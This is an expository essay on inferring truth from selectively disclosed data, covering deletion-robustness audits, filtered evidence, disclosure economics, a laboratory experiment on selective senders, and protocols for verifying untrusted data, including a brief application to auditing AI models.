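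For many real regressions with more than three variables, neither Freund and Hopkins's methods nor earlier ones could prove a useful minimum for the number of records that must be deleted to reverse a result's sign. They did design a method that works on some simulated data. For 1,000 records with four variables and a strong trend, it proved that reversing the sign would require deleting at least 10% of them.

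Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, solve the problem exactly for a single regression coefficient. They first adjust the data for any other variables and then keep those adjustments fixed. Deleting a set of records lowers the coefficient by

(the sum of x × residual over the deleted records) ÷ (the sum of x² over the kept records).

A deletion can therefore have a large effect by making the top of this fraction large or the bottom small. To find the best k records, the algorithm starts with a guess at the largest possible change. It gives each record a score of x × residual + guess × x², selects the k records with the highest scores, and calculates the change that deleting them would cause. That change becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the selection stays the same. Choosing 100,000 records from a million took less than a fifth of a second, and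 a typical run needed three rounds.

The exact results show why the greedy method can fail. The best set of ten records to remove may not contain the best set of nine, but a greedy search never puts a record back. In the microcredit trial in Mongolia, one such change in the best set left the greedy method with a much weaker selection from then on. The new algorithm does not cover every kind of analysis, and it would need approximations for most methods other than least squares.

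### A defect or a real minority

Suppose the buyer checks the two long-lasting seals and finds that a clerk typed 44 and 50 instead of 24 and 20. Then her result was a mistake, and she found it through the audit. But the new seal may really last twice as long in one part out of five. In that case the average gain of three months is real, and deleting the two records would remove the most important fact in the file. A buyer of thousands of parts can rely on the average, but someone buying a single part may care more that eight of the ten new seals lasted no longer than 26 months.

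Freund and Hopkins describe the same ambiguity. A small influential set may arise because the sample differs by a few per cent from the population, or because a small part of the population drives the effect. The buyer cannot tell from the audit which explanation is right, but she can find out by inspecting the records or testing more parts.

*Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) describes a statistical test that can help an analyst decide which records to examine. It checks whether the most influential set of records has more influence than ordinary sampling would produce. The test excludes that set, divides the remaining records into blocks, and finds the largest influence in each block. It uses these values to estimate how large the maximum would usually be in the full sample. In one example, the finding that rugged terrain hinders economic development in most of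 the world but not in Africa may depend on two small island nations. Excessive influence would justify a closer look at those countries, but it would not show that their data were wrong.

Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep fragile results but to be more cautious about applying them elsewhere. If a few very profitable households account for a loan programme's average benefit, the benefit may be real, but another region may have no such households. A researcher who deletes influential records until the result looks stable is choosing which data are kept, just as the adversary does.

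### Records that are already missing

The audit measures how further deletions could change a result, but the buyer needs to know what the withheld records would have shown. In the supplier's file, 50 of 950 parts are faulty, so she might conclude that the process fails less than 8% of the time. The true rate is 10%, and restoring just 29 of the 50 withheld fault records would raise the observed rate above 8%. Her conclusion still looks very robust in the audit, because she would have to delete 326 sound records, about a third of the file, to raise the rate that far.

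The complete sample supports the true conclusion that the rate is above 8%, but deleting 22 of its 100 fault records would reverse that conclusion. In an audit, the true conclusion would therefore look much more fragile than the false one. A supplier can make a false conclusion look even more robust by withholding more fault records. If it withholds all 100, the buyer sees a fault rate of zero, and deleting more records can't change that.

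A robust result is therefore not evidence that the supplier left the file alone. To allow for the missing records, the buyer has to consider what they could contain, as she would when calculating worst-case bounds. A selector could also use the audit to choose what to withhold, a risk that Konrad and Kuschnig acknowledge in their 2026 paper. The inspector, who holds the complete sample, could run the same calculation and tell the buyer that it takes 22 deletions to bring the fault rate below 8%. If the buyer knew that no more than 20 records were missing, she could then reject any file with a fault rate below 8%.

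## Drawing conclusions from a sample chosen to persuade

The buyer's worst-case range of 50 to 100 faults in the complete sample does not take into account that the supplier wants her to see few faults. If she is sure that the supplier withheld only fault records, she can conclude that the complete sample contained exactly 100 faults, or 10%.

She treats the file as something the supplier chose. She asks how likely the supplier would have been to hand over this file if the process were good, and how likely if it were bad.

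### Three heads out of ten flips

*Filtered Evidence*, a glossary entry on the discussion site LessWrong, calls evidence "filtered" if somebody selected it because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates the problem with a biased coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone who never lies flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the reporter chose which flips to mention.

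The likelihood ratio measures the evidence in the report. It is the probability of the report if the coin favours heads divided by its probability if the coin favours tails.

| How the reporter chooses | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Picks three flips at random and reports how they landed | 8 | 89% |
| Reports three heads whenever there are at least three | 1.4 | 59% |
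| Reports every head and no tails | 1/16 | 6% |

If the reporter picked the flips at random, each head is twice as likely with a heads-biased coin, so three heads give a likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If he reports every head, the other seven flips were tails. Each tail halves the ratio, which brings it down to 8/128, or 1/16. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, works through both cases.

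Suppose a reporter shows three heads whenever the ten flips include at least three. He can do this 99.7% of the time with a heads-biased coin and 70.1% of the time with a tails-biased one, so his report favors the heads-biased coin by a ratio of 0.997/0.701, or about 1.4. The report is weak evidence because a tails-biased coin gives fewer than three heads only about 30% of the time. With 100 flips, either coin would almost certainly give him three heads, so the report would provide almost no evidence.

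Yudkowsky's rule is to update on the fact that the reporter made a particular statement, just as a Monty Hall contestant must consider how the host chose which door to open. In one variant, the host opens an empty door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, so she should never switch.

Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome evidence. Someone who has taken a side in a dispute probably already knows the best arguments for it, so an opponent's one-sided case gives her no reason to infer that there are more facts in her favour that she hasn't heard. She should be more careful when she hears only one side of a question that is new to her. Courts try to avoid that situation by hearing two parties with opposite motives, much as the buyer could learn the exact number of faults by combining the supplier's file with the rival bidder's.

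### When the learner is unsure of the rule

A learner who knows the reporter's rule can allow for it, but Davis stresses that a learner who is mistaken about the rule can go badly wrong. The same three heads justify a probability of 89% under one rule and 6% under another. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, 10,000 flips will include about 100 tails. By truthfully reporting only those tails, a reporter whom everyone trusts to be impartial could convince people that the coin strongly favours tails.

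Too much suspicion also leads to errors. If the 50 missing inspection records were lost by accident, a buyer who assumes they all showed faults will estimate the fault rate at 10%, when it was probably close to 5.3%. Her estimate is more precise than the worst-case range, but it is only as reliable as her beliefs about what the supplier did.

A learner who is unsure which rule the reporter follows can average over the three rules in the table. If she finds them equally plausible, she averages the probability of this exact report over the rules for each coin and gets a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which makes it 57% likely that the coin favours heads. The probability that the reporter shows three heads whenever he can also rises from 33% to 74%, because that rule produces such reports much more often than the others do.

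Real selectors could be following any of a vast number of rules. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), another LessWrong essay, Abram Demski argues that modelling the filter is itself hard. A speaker's rule can be any procedure, including one that takes account of what he plans to say later. To work out why he made one statement, a listener may in the worst case have to know everything he will ever say, and no algorithm can predict that for every possible speaker. Demski's argument rules out a perfect general solution, but a buyer may do well enough with a short list of rules that suppliers commonly follow. She will be misled if this supplier's rule is neither on the list nor close to one that is.

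Comparing several reporters helps if only one of them is selective, because that person's reports will differ from the others', but it helps much less if they all select in the same way. Davis imagines a town where people face social punishment unless they report at least three facts that suit the local party for every fact that suits its opponents. Well-meaning residents then give similarly lopsided accounts, and a newcomer who compares them finds nothing wrong. Davis suggests that people who cannot report everything should at least make their selection rule known, so that others can correct for it.

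### Why withholding can unravel

In the coin example, the reporter's rule is given. Economists instead ask which rule a self-interested selector would adopt if he knew how the learner would interpret his report. They look for an *equilibrium*, in which neither party could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie, but he can be vague. Suppose he labels the box "at least six apples". If it held seven, he could have promised at least seven and charged more, so a rational customer concludes that it holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, the customer concludes that a box with no label is empty. Because customers assume the lowest number a label allows, the seller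 does best to state the true number. Among several sellers, the one with the fullest box reveals its contents, which lowers what customers expect of the remaining boxes, so the seller with the next fullest box does the same, and so on down to the empty one. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a general version. A salesman has data about his product, and the buyer knows how many pieces he has, so she can tell if any are missing. He may conceal data but not misreport it. She buys more when she expects higher quality. The proof takes three steps.

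1. The salesman can always reveal everything. If he conceals something, the buyer's estimate of quality must therefore be at least as high as the full data would justify.
2. In equilibrium, the buyer understands his strategy, so her estimates are right on average over all the data he might have had.
3. Estimates that are never too low and are right on average can never be too high either. The buyer therefore always reaches the estimate that the full data would have given her.

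A buyer of parts who knows that the inspector wrote 1,000 records can count every missing one as a fault. The supplier then gains nothing by withholding a fault record and harms itself by withholding a sound one. If she receives 950 records with 50 faults, she concludes that there were 100 faults, and she doesn't need to know how the supplier chose which records to withhold. If the records went missing by accident, her estimate is too high, but the supplier has a good reason to look for them.

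Unravelling is incomplete if the buyer has no time to examine all the data. Milgrom shows that when the buyer can examine only k observations, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. A department chair who has time to read only three of a candidate's papers should therefore treat the weakest of the three as an upper limit on the quality of the rest, though she still doesn't know how far below that limit they are.

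Grossman also considers qualities that a seller cannot prove directly, such as how well a car was built. If badly built cars break down more often, the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns instead. Customers who dislike risk would value full coverage, so they take an incomplete warranty as a sign that the seller expects breakdowns. Customers could draw the same conclusion about a parts supplier that withholds inspection records if it also refused to pay for faulty parts.

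### When the learner does not know how much data exists

Milgrom's proof assumes, in effect, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying a salesman whose amount of data is random and unverifiable. In 1985, Ronald Dye showed that such uncertainty can stop the unravelling. In his model, the selector has either one piece of evidence or none, and the learner knows only the probability of each. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) takes this model as a starting point.

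Suppose a laboratory scores the quality of suppliers' parts, and every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Nine in ten suppliers have a score, and the rest cannot prove that they have none. If buyers took silence to mean a score of 0, they would underestimate the suppliers without a score, whose parts average 50. In equilibrium, buyers expect a quality of about 24 from a silent supplier, so suppliers with lower scores keep quiet and those with higher scores disclose them. About a third of the silent suppliers have no score and average 50, while the other two thirds average 12. Together they average about 24, so the buyers' estimate is correct for the group as a whole.

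Buyers' estimate for the silent group is wrong for most of its members. Suppliers with scores below 24 do better than they would if everyone knew the truth, and those with no score do worse as a result, because buyers treat them as much worse than they probably are. The more certain buyers are that a supplier has a score, the less the supplier gains by staying silent. If half of all suppliers have a score, those scoring below 41 stay silent. If 99% have one, the threshold falls to 9, and if all do, it falls to 0 and the market unravels as Grossman described.

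### Trimming data to imitate a better sample

Gao extends the problem to selectors with large data sets. The learner knows that the selector may have started with more data than it has shown, but not how much more. The selector wants the learner to believe that the true state is as good as possible, and it can drop any records. In equilibrium, it either hands over everything or trims its data until they look exactly like a complete, honest sample from a better state.

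Gao's main example is a developer who wants to prove that a prediction algorithm is good. If the algorithm forecasts rain, its results might be distributed as follows.

| Forecast and outcome | Good algorithm | Poor algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No rain forecast, no rain | 60% | 40% |
| Rain forecast, rain | 20% | 20% |
| Rain forecast, no rain | 10% | 30% |
| No rain forecast, rain | 10% | 10% |

With 1,500 forecasts from a poor algorithm, a developer has 600 correct forecasts of dry weather, as many as a good algorithm would produce in 1,000 forecasts. The developer deletes 350 of the 450 false alarms, along with some forecasts of the other two kinds, and hands over a file of 1,000 with the frequencies of a good algorithm. The developer therefore needs one and a half times as much data as an honest developer with a good algorithm would need to produce the same file. This is the same calculation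 that showed how much more data imitation requires for inspection records.

Every file the learner receives has the frequencies of a good algorithm, so she can learn something from the file's size but nothing from its frequencies. Suppose that each developer has up to 3,000 forecasts, most commonly around 1,500, and that good and poor algorithms are equally likely. If every developer hands over the largest file that looks like a good algorithm's, Gao's formulas give these probabilities.

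| Forecasts in the file | Probability that the algorithm is good |
|---|---|
| 1,000 or fewer | 31% |
| 1,250 | 43% |
| 1,500 | 57% |
| 1,800 | 73% |
| 2,000 or more | 100% |

A developer with a poor algorithm can fill a file of at most 2,000, so only larger files are impossible to imitate. If a file has 2,000 or less, the learner must consider that the developer may have cut it down from a larger one.

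Developers with poor algorithms and plenty of data do better than they would if the learner saw everything. With 2,700 forecasts, such a developer can assemble a file of 1,800 that convinces the learner the algorithm is 73% likely to be good. Developers with good algorithms and little data do worse. A developer who hands over all 900 results from a good algorithm lowers the learner's confidence in it from 50% to 31%. No honest developer does better in this equilibrium than under full information.

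Gao proves that every selector is worse off if the learner expects selectors to have more data, because she then suspects that more was left out of any given file. As she becomes more certain how much data the selector has, the outcome approaches full disclosure. If she knew that the developer had made exactly 1,500 forecasts, she could tell that a file of 1,000 was missing 500.

With more than two possible states, having few bad results can be a handicap. Gao adds a medium-quality algorithm that misses rain in only 5% of cases, half as often as the good one. Its distribution over the four rows of the table is 40%, 25%, 30% and 5%. A file that looks like a good algorithm's must have 10% missed rains. A developer with 3,000 forecasts from the medium-quality algorithm has 150 missed rains, so the file can have at most 1,500 records. A developer with 3,000 forecasts from the poor algorithm has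 300 missed rains and can fill a file of 2,000, which can make that file the more convincing one.

Like most such models, this one has more than one equilibrium. Gao focuses on the one where selectors hand over everything unless they gain by trimming, and shows that it is the best equilibrium for the learner. The learner could not do better even by announcing in advance a fixed response to each possible file. The model also assumes unlimited data, so chance never distorts the frequencies, but Gao shows that the predictions for finite data sets approach the model's as the data sets grow.

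### An experiment with urns

These models assume that selectors and learners reason correctly about each other. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 414 students in New York. In each round, a computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. The balls in the urns were lettered A to D.

| Urn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
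| Red | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

A student, the sender, saw the colour of the urn and the letters on the balls drawn from it, and could show some of those balls to a receiver. The receiver then stated how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more when this number was higher, and receivers earned more, on average, when it was accurate. Senders could show at most one ball in some sessions and at most three in others. The number of balls drawn was 10, 50 or the most the sender could show. Everyone knew these numbers, so any mistakes came from misjudging the selection and not from uncertainty about how many balls had been drawn. Each student played 30 rounds, and the researchers analysed the last 15.

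If senders always show their best balls, how strongly an A favors the red urn depends heavily on how many balls they chose from. An A from a single draw makes the red urn 82% likely. An A that is the best of 10 balls makes it 60% likely, and one that is the best of 50 leaves the probability at almost exactly 50%, because 50 draws from a yellow urn include at least one A more than 99% of the time.

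But some selection can help the receiver. If the sender draws three balls, a red urn produces three As only 9% of the time. If the sender draws ten, they can show three As 90% of the time when the urn is red and 7% of the time when it is yellow, so the receiver can tell the urns apart well by whether the sender shows three As. If the sender draws 50, they can show three As 89% of the time even when the urn is yellow. A receiver who has time for only three balls should learn more from the best three of ten than from three chosen at random, but very little from the best three of 50.

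Senders mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Suppose an A counts as 4 points and a D or an unshown ball as 1. Senders who could show one ball then averaged 2.3 points when they had no choice of balls and 3.6 when they chose from 10 or 50. Senders with no choice often held back bad evidence, showing only about two thirds of the balls they could. Those who chose from 10 or 50 showed at least 95%, since they nearly always had something favourable to show. In the rounds analysed, 24% of senders always followed the most selective strategy, and 56% did so at least 80% of the time.

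Farina and colleagues measured how much information got through by calculating the correlation between the receivers' guesses and the true colour. They also calculated what the correlation would have been if receivers had responded perfectly to the senders' actual behaviour.

| Balls shown at most | Balls drawn | Predicted correlation | With perfect receivers | With actual receivers | Receivers' excess optimism (points out of 100) |
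|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 12.1 |

Receivers understood that senders were selecting, but they did not correct for it enough. Their average guess after seeing a single A fell from 82% when one ball was drawn to 64% when 50 were drawn. When senders could show three balls, receivers' guesses after equally good messages were 28 points lower if the sender had chosen from 50 balls instead of three, but they should have been 43 points lower.

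The last column shows how far the average guess exceeded the best possible response to the senders' actual behaviour. Receivers were too optimistic in every version of the game, though the evidence was weaker in the version with three balls from ten. Their errors were similar in size whether a sender had hidden a bad ball or picked out a good one, but picking out good balls did more harm overall because it was much more common. Farina and colleagues can explain the pattern if some receivers take whatever they see at face value, like someone who always gives three reported heads a likelihood ratio of 8.

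### Senders who avoided deceiving

Senders conveyed more information than the theory predicts in most versions of the game, and far more when they chose from 50 balls. The main reason was a minority of senders whom Farina and colleagues call *deception averse*. When the urn was red, these senders showed their best balls like everyone else. When it was yellow, they held back their good balls and often showed their worst ones. The rules did not require this, since every ball they could have shown was genuine.

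They made up 17% of the senders who could show three balls out of 50, and 9% of those who chose from 10. With 50 balls to choose from, these honest senders earned an average of 51 points per round, compared with 65 for senders who followed the predicted strategy. With 10 balls, they earned 32, compared with 60.

If every sender shows the best of 50 balls, an A is no evidence about the urn, but it is some evidence if some senders would not show an A from a yellow urn. The buyer of parts would need to know how many suppliers have such scruples. The experiment is a poor guide to that because the students played for about a dollar per round, while a supplier may stand to lose a contract.

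### Rules that require disclosure

Regulators often respond to hidden evidence by making disclosure compulsory. In the experiment, this would require senders to show as many balls as they are allowed to. Farina and colleagues conclude that such a rule would do almost nothing when senders have many balls to choose from, because senders already show nearly the full number and could still pick which ones.

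When senders cannot choose among balls, compulsory disclosure prevents them from hiding bad evidence, but it also prevents deception-averse senders from withholding a misleadingly good ball. These effects roughly cancel. The researchers estimate that, if receivers respond perfectly, compulsory disclosure would lower the correlation from 0.46 to 0.44 when one ball is drawn and from 0.73 to 0.69 when three are. They also simulated the one-ball game with receivers who make mistakes. The correlation stayed at 0.32 if receivers behaved as before, and rose to 0.34 if disclosure made the evidence easier for them to interpret. The rule would do better in a population with fewer deception-averse senders.

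Selection is harder to prevent, and Farina and colleagues warn that each remedy they consider may backfire. A recruiter could give a candidate less to choose from by specifying which parts of their work history to report, but a moderate amount of choice sometimes makes the evidence more informative, as with the best three balls of ten. The recruiter could also ask for two letters of recommendation instead of one, but this could do more harm than good if the recruiter has little attention to spare. In theory, seeing more of the available evidence always helps a receiver who interprets it correctly. In the experiment, raising the limit from one ball to three more than doubled the correlation when senders had 10 balls, from 0.26 to 0.62. When senders had 50 balls, three were still too few to help. The correlation went from 0.23 to 0.15, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

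## Collecting data so that omissions can be detected

A buyer who receives 950 records without knowing how many there should be can do little about the missing ones. She can do much more if she plans for omissions before the inspections begin, and the simplest precaution takes almost no effort.

### Random requests against a register

Suppose every inspection gets a number as soon as it starts, and someone the supplier doesn't control keeps the list of numbers. A buyer who receives the whole file can compare it with the list and find every missing record. If the records are too long or too costly to check in full, she can instead pick numbers at random from the list and ask the supplier for those records.

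If the supplier has withheld 5% of the records in the register, each random request has a 95% chance of missing them. The probability that 59 requests all miss is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, so the chance of finding a gap is about 95%. This holds whether the register has 1,000 records or a million, because only the share withheld matters.

| Share of records withheld | Random requests needed to find a gap with 95% probability |
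|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of random requests needed for a 95% chance of detecting an omission is roughly three divided by the share of records withheld. Random requests are therefore a poor way to catch a supplier who hides one important record. If one record out of 1,000 is missing, 59 requests have only a 5.9% chance of including it.

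*AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling issued by the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of public companies, tells auditors to consider whether their conclusion would change if all the missing items were wrong. They need not examine those items if the conclusion would stay the same, but should consider other ways of getting the evidence if it would change. In either case, they should ask whether the reason for the gap suggests fraud. A buyer who follows this rule counts each missing record as a fault. With 50 of the 100 fault records withheld, 59 requests typically yield 53 sound records, three faults and three gaps. Counting the gaps as faults gives the correct rate of about 10%.

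Because the buyer chose the requested records at random, Hoeffding's inequality applies to them too. But 59 records give a tolerance of 18 percentage points, so they are much better for finding gaps than for estimating the fault rate.

The buyer should choose which numbers to request after the register closes, so that the supplier cannot predict them. Several buyers can share one set of requests if they derive it from a public random event such as a lottery draw. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris suggest this method for choosing test cases that many auditors will use (*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, 2026).

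### Late registration and control of the numbering

A register helps detect omissions only if the supplier registers each inspection before anyone knows the result. A supplier who inspects 1,000 parts before registering them can leave out 50 faulty ones. The register then has 950 entries, and the supplier can produce a result for every one, so requesting the registered results doesn't reveal the omissions.

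A supplier that controls the numbering of its records can hide omissions. It can delete 50 of 1,000 records and renumber the rest from 1 to 950, or inspect a doubtful part twice and number only the better result.

*AS 2315* warns about this problem in accounting. An auditor can't find unrecorded items by sampling recorded ones, and has to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. The auditor can check later payments for unrecorded purchases, and shipping documents for unrecorded sales. Similarly, the buyer can pick parts from the production log or the warehouse and ask for the inspection record of each. If 5% of the parts have no record, a sample of 59 will probably include at least one of them. This works only if the second source doesn't have the same gaps. For example, if a supplier scraps faulty parts and destroys their records, sampling from the warehouse won't reveal the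 omission.

If there is no independent registrar, the supplier can publish a *hash* of each record when it creates the record. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two records with the same code. The supplier then can't change a record unnoticed, and a hash without a matching record shows that a record was deleted. But the supplier can still leave out a faulty part by not publishing a hash for it.

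### Announcing in advance what will count

A department chair assessing a job candidate cannot make the candidate's supporter keep a register, but she can announce the test that a submitted paper must pass. Zhang and colleagues analyse such announcements. In their examples, the candidate has 50 papers, the supporter submits one, and the chair accepts the candidate if that paper passes her test.

| Share of excellent papers (good candidate, weak candidate) | What the chair asks for | Good candidate accepted | Weak candidate accepted |
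|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 0.5% | An excellent paper | 92% | 22% |
| 95%, 5% | An excellent paper | nearly 100% | 92% |
| 95%, 5% | An excellent paper that also meets an irrelevant condition | 91% | 12% |

In the first row, excellent papers are rare, and the supporter's selection helps the chair. A random paper would be excellent 5% of the time for a good candidate and 0.5% of the time for a weak one, so she would learn very little from one. When she asks for the best of 50, the supporter searches all of them for her.

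In the second row, excellent papers are common, so selection ruins the test. One randomly chosen paper would have separated the candidates well, but even a weak candidate usually has at least one excellent paper among 50.

The test in the third row fixes the problem by adding a condition unrelated to quality, such as a particular pattern of letters at a fixed place in the text. One paper in 20 meets the condition by chance, so a good candidate has on average 2.4 excellent papers that meet it, and a weak one has 0.125. (Zhang and colleagues give the good candidate's chance of passing as 0.92, but their formula yields 0.912.) The chair should choose the condition shortly before the decision, so that nobody can write papers to fit it.

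She also needs to know roughly how many papers there are. With 500 papers instead of 50, a weak candidate would meet the same condition 71% of the time, so she would have to make it stricter.

When the supporter submits a single record, the best rules accept those whose likelihood ratio, for a good candidate against a weak one, is high enough. Suppose the supporter has a very large number of records and the chair makes her condition correspondingly strict. Her error rates then depend only on the highest likelihood ratio, r, that any record can have:

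probability of rejecting a weak candidate = (probability of rejecting a good one)^(1/r).

The ratio r is 10 in the first row and 19 in the other two. Under the formula, a chair who wants to accept 92% of good candidates must also accept 22% of weak ones when r is 10 and 12% when r is 19. The total variation distance between good and weak candidates is only 4.5 points in the first row and 90 points in the third. The chair still does fairly well in both, because even a rare record can be good evidence if the supporter does the searching.

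If the chair asks for several records, it may be better to request a specific combination than to ask for the owner's best. Suppose a coin is good if it is fair and bad if it lands heads 99% of the time or tails 99% of the time. The owner flips the coin ten times and may show two of the flips. Neither heads nor tails is better evidence of fairness, but the chair can ask for one of each. A fair coin passes this test 99.8% of the time, and a bad coin passes less than 10% of the time.

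In general, the chair can make the chance of a wrong decision fall exponentially with the number of records submitted, even if the selector has an unlimited supply. When the highest ratio is 19, ten records are enough to reduce that chance to about 5%. These results assume that the records are genuine, that the chair keeps to her announced rule, and that she knows how good and weak candidates differ. A second paper by Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, *Distinguishing Distributions When Samples Are Strategically Transformed* (2019), gives conditions under which a learner can still tell good from bad when the selector may also modify records.

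### Checking the file against fresh draws

A buyer who can inspect some parts herself can compare the results with the supplier's file. She needs to inspect about 350 randomly chosen parts to tell a true fault rate of 10% from the 5.3% in the file, with roughly a 5% chance of error in either direction.

Inspecting only hot parts reduces the number of inspections needed. The supplier deleted only records of hot, faulty parts, so the file shows a fault rate of 40% among hot parts when the true rate is 60%. Inspecting about 65 hot parts is enough to tell these rates apart. Finding that many would require checking the oven temperatures of about 430 parts, since only 15% of parts are hot, but reading a temperature from a log may cost much less than inspecting a part.

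The supplier must have no say in which parts she inspects. It must also hand over its file before it learns what she found, or it could remove records to match her results.

A buyer who doesn't know where to look can test a whole class of yes-or-no rules. In an example from Bun and colleagues, researchers know how medical features are distributed in the general population and want to know whether any simple rule picks out a group that is over-represented among patients with a certain disease. They can use one sample of patients to estimate how often each rule in the class gives a "yes", compare each estimate with the reference value, and reject the reference if any gap is too large. This takes as many draws as uniform convergence over the class, on the order of d/ε². The buyer can run the same test with the supplier's file as the reference.

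That many draws would also let her estimate all the frequencies without the file, so the test can expose a dishonest supplier but doesn't reduce the number of inspections she needs. To inspect less, she has to let the supplier do work that she can check.

### Letting the supplier do most of the inspecting

Couteau and his co-authors study how much an untrusted party can help estimate a single frequency. A simple version of their method, applied to the factory, has three steps.

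1. The buyer picks 1,000 parts at random from current production.
2. The supplier inspects all of them and reports a result for each.
3. The buyer inspects 59 of them again, chosen at random after she has the reports.

If the supplier misreported 5% of the results, she has a 95% chance of catching it by inspecting 59 parts instead of 1,000. If she finds no discrepancy, she can take the reported rate to be within about 9.3 percentage points of the true rate, allowing 4.3 points for sampling error and 5 for undetected misreporting.

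To tell apart two rates that differ by g, the learner needs on the order of 1/g inspections of her own and 1/g² random draws, so halving g doubles the inspections and quadruples the draws. The supplier can do the rest of the inspecting, but the learner must still choose the parts. Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of interaction can reduce the number of draws unless the rates are close to 0% or 100%.

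The intended application is auditing AI models, where a person may have to judge whether each answer is harmful. The model's owner pays for most of these judgements, and the auditor repeats a few. If a public program generates the test cases from random numbers, the auditor can check the work with only about 1/g calls to the program. The result describes the model's behaviour on generated cases, which may differ from its behaviour in actual use.

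Honest inspectors can also disagree, which shrinks the effective gap by twice their disagreement rate. If the supplier's and the buyer's inspectors would give different results for 1% of parts, a gap of 5 percentage points shrinks to 3. The method fails if the disagreement rate is half the original gap or more.

### Claims about a whole distribution

Help from the supplier makes a large difference when a property would otherwise take very many draws to estimate. In the mould example, each record names one of N possible moulds, and the buyer wants to know how many are in use. In general, she needs nearly N draws to find out, because many moulds may each be used very rarely. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) began the study of how a proof from someone who knows the distribution can reduce the number of draws needed.

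The simplest proof that nothing was omitted is a complete description, such as a supplier's list of every mould and how often the factory uses it. If the list leaves out moulds that make 5% of the parts, a random sample of 59 parts will probably include at least one from an unlisted mould.

Catching a supplier that lists moulds it doesn't use takes more draws. Suppose it claims to use a million moulds equally often but really uses half of them. Most moulds will be missing from a small sample whether or not they are used, so the buyer can again count repeats. Among 6,000 random parts, she should find about 18 pairs from the same mould if the claim is true and 36 if it is false. Checking a full description of N moulds this way takes on the order of √N draws, because that is when repeats begin to appear.

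In 2022 Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum showed that a short exchange can replace a full list of a million frequencies for any property that doesn't depend on the names of the outcomes. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples: the number of outcomes in use, the entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread), and the distance from a uniform distribution. With N possible outcomes, a learner working alone needs nearly N draws for each of these, but with an untrusted helper she needs about √N, apart from logarithmic factors. For a million outcomes, she would need about a thousand draws instead of about a million.

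This saving depends on her keeping some of her random choices secret. If her messages may contain only random bits that are independent of her sample, the best known method needs about N^(2/3) draws, or 10,000 for a million outcomes, and nobody knows whether fewer would suffice.

A guessing game shows why secrecy helps. Suppose the supplier wants to prove that the factory does *not* use all million moulds equally. The buyer secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to name the mould of a random part or a mould picked at random from the catalogue, and the supplier has to say which it was. If the factory used all the moulds equally, the supplier could only guess, and would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten rounds right. If the factory uses only 10,000 of them, the supplier can answer correctly 99.5% of the time. Du and colleagues cite recent work in which a learner can check some claims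 of this kind with a number of draws that doesn't depend on N.

Showing the supplier her sample may reveal confidential information. Du and colleagues therefore require *differential privacy*, which limits how much the exchange can depend on any one record. They prove that, under a very strict version of this requirement, secret choices no longer give an advantage in protocols with one message each way.

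Most of these guarantees hold against a cheating supplier with unlimited computing power. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) covers almost any property that a computer can check efficiently, again with about √N draws, but it assumes that the supplier cannot find two inputs with the same hash.

An honest supplier may also need many draws to prove that its distribution has a property. *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) shows that for several natural properties, if a proof is to let the buyer use fewer draws than she would need to test the property alone, the supplier must use at least as many as it would need to learn the whole distribution. A factory that logs all its production can probably meet this requirement, but a broker who has seen only a few thousand parts cannot.

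### Checking a rule that someone else learned

The buyer may want a prediction rule from the supplier instead of a description. She can measure the rule's error on a modest sample of her own. If the supplier offers "no part is faulty", she will find that it is wrong about 10% of the time. Finding out whether another rule in the class would do better is harder. In this example, "hot parts are faulty" does better, with an error of 7%.

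*PAC verification* addresses this second problem. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) reports that Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced it so that someone with little data could check an untrusted learner's results. The checker must either end up with a rule nearly as good as the best in the class or reject.

One method is to ask the untrusted party to label many cases, including some whose labels the checker already knows from her own random sample. If the party can't tell which ones these are, it risks being caught whenever it lies. With 59 known cases, a party that lies about 5% of all cases is caught about 95% of the time.

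The checker can also test a supplied file before learning from it. If she has verified that every rule in her class has about the same error rate on the file as on the true distribution, she can safely choose the rule with the fewest errors on the file. Bun and colleagues show that tests of this general kind yield PAC verification, and that some forms of PAC verification yield such tests. They use this connection to design new protocols for rules made up of several intervals or rectangles.

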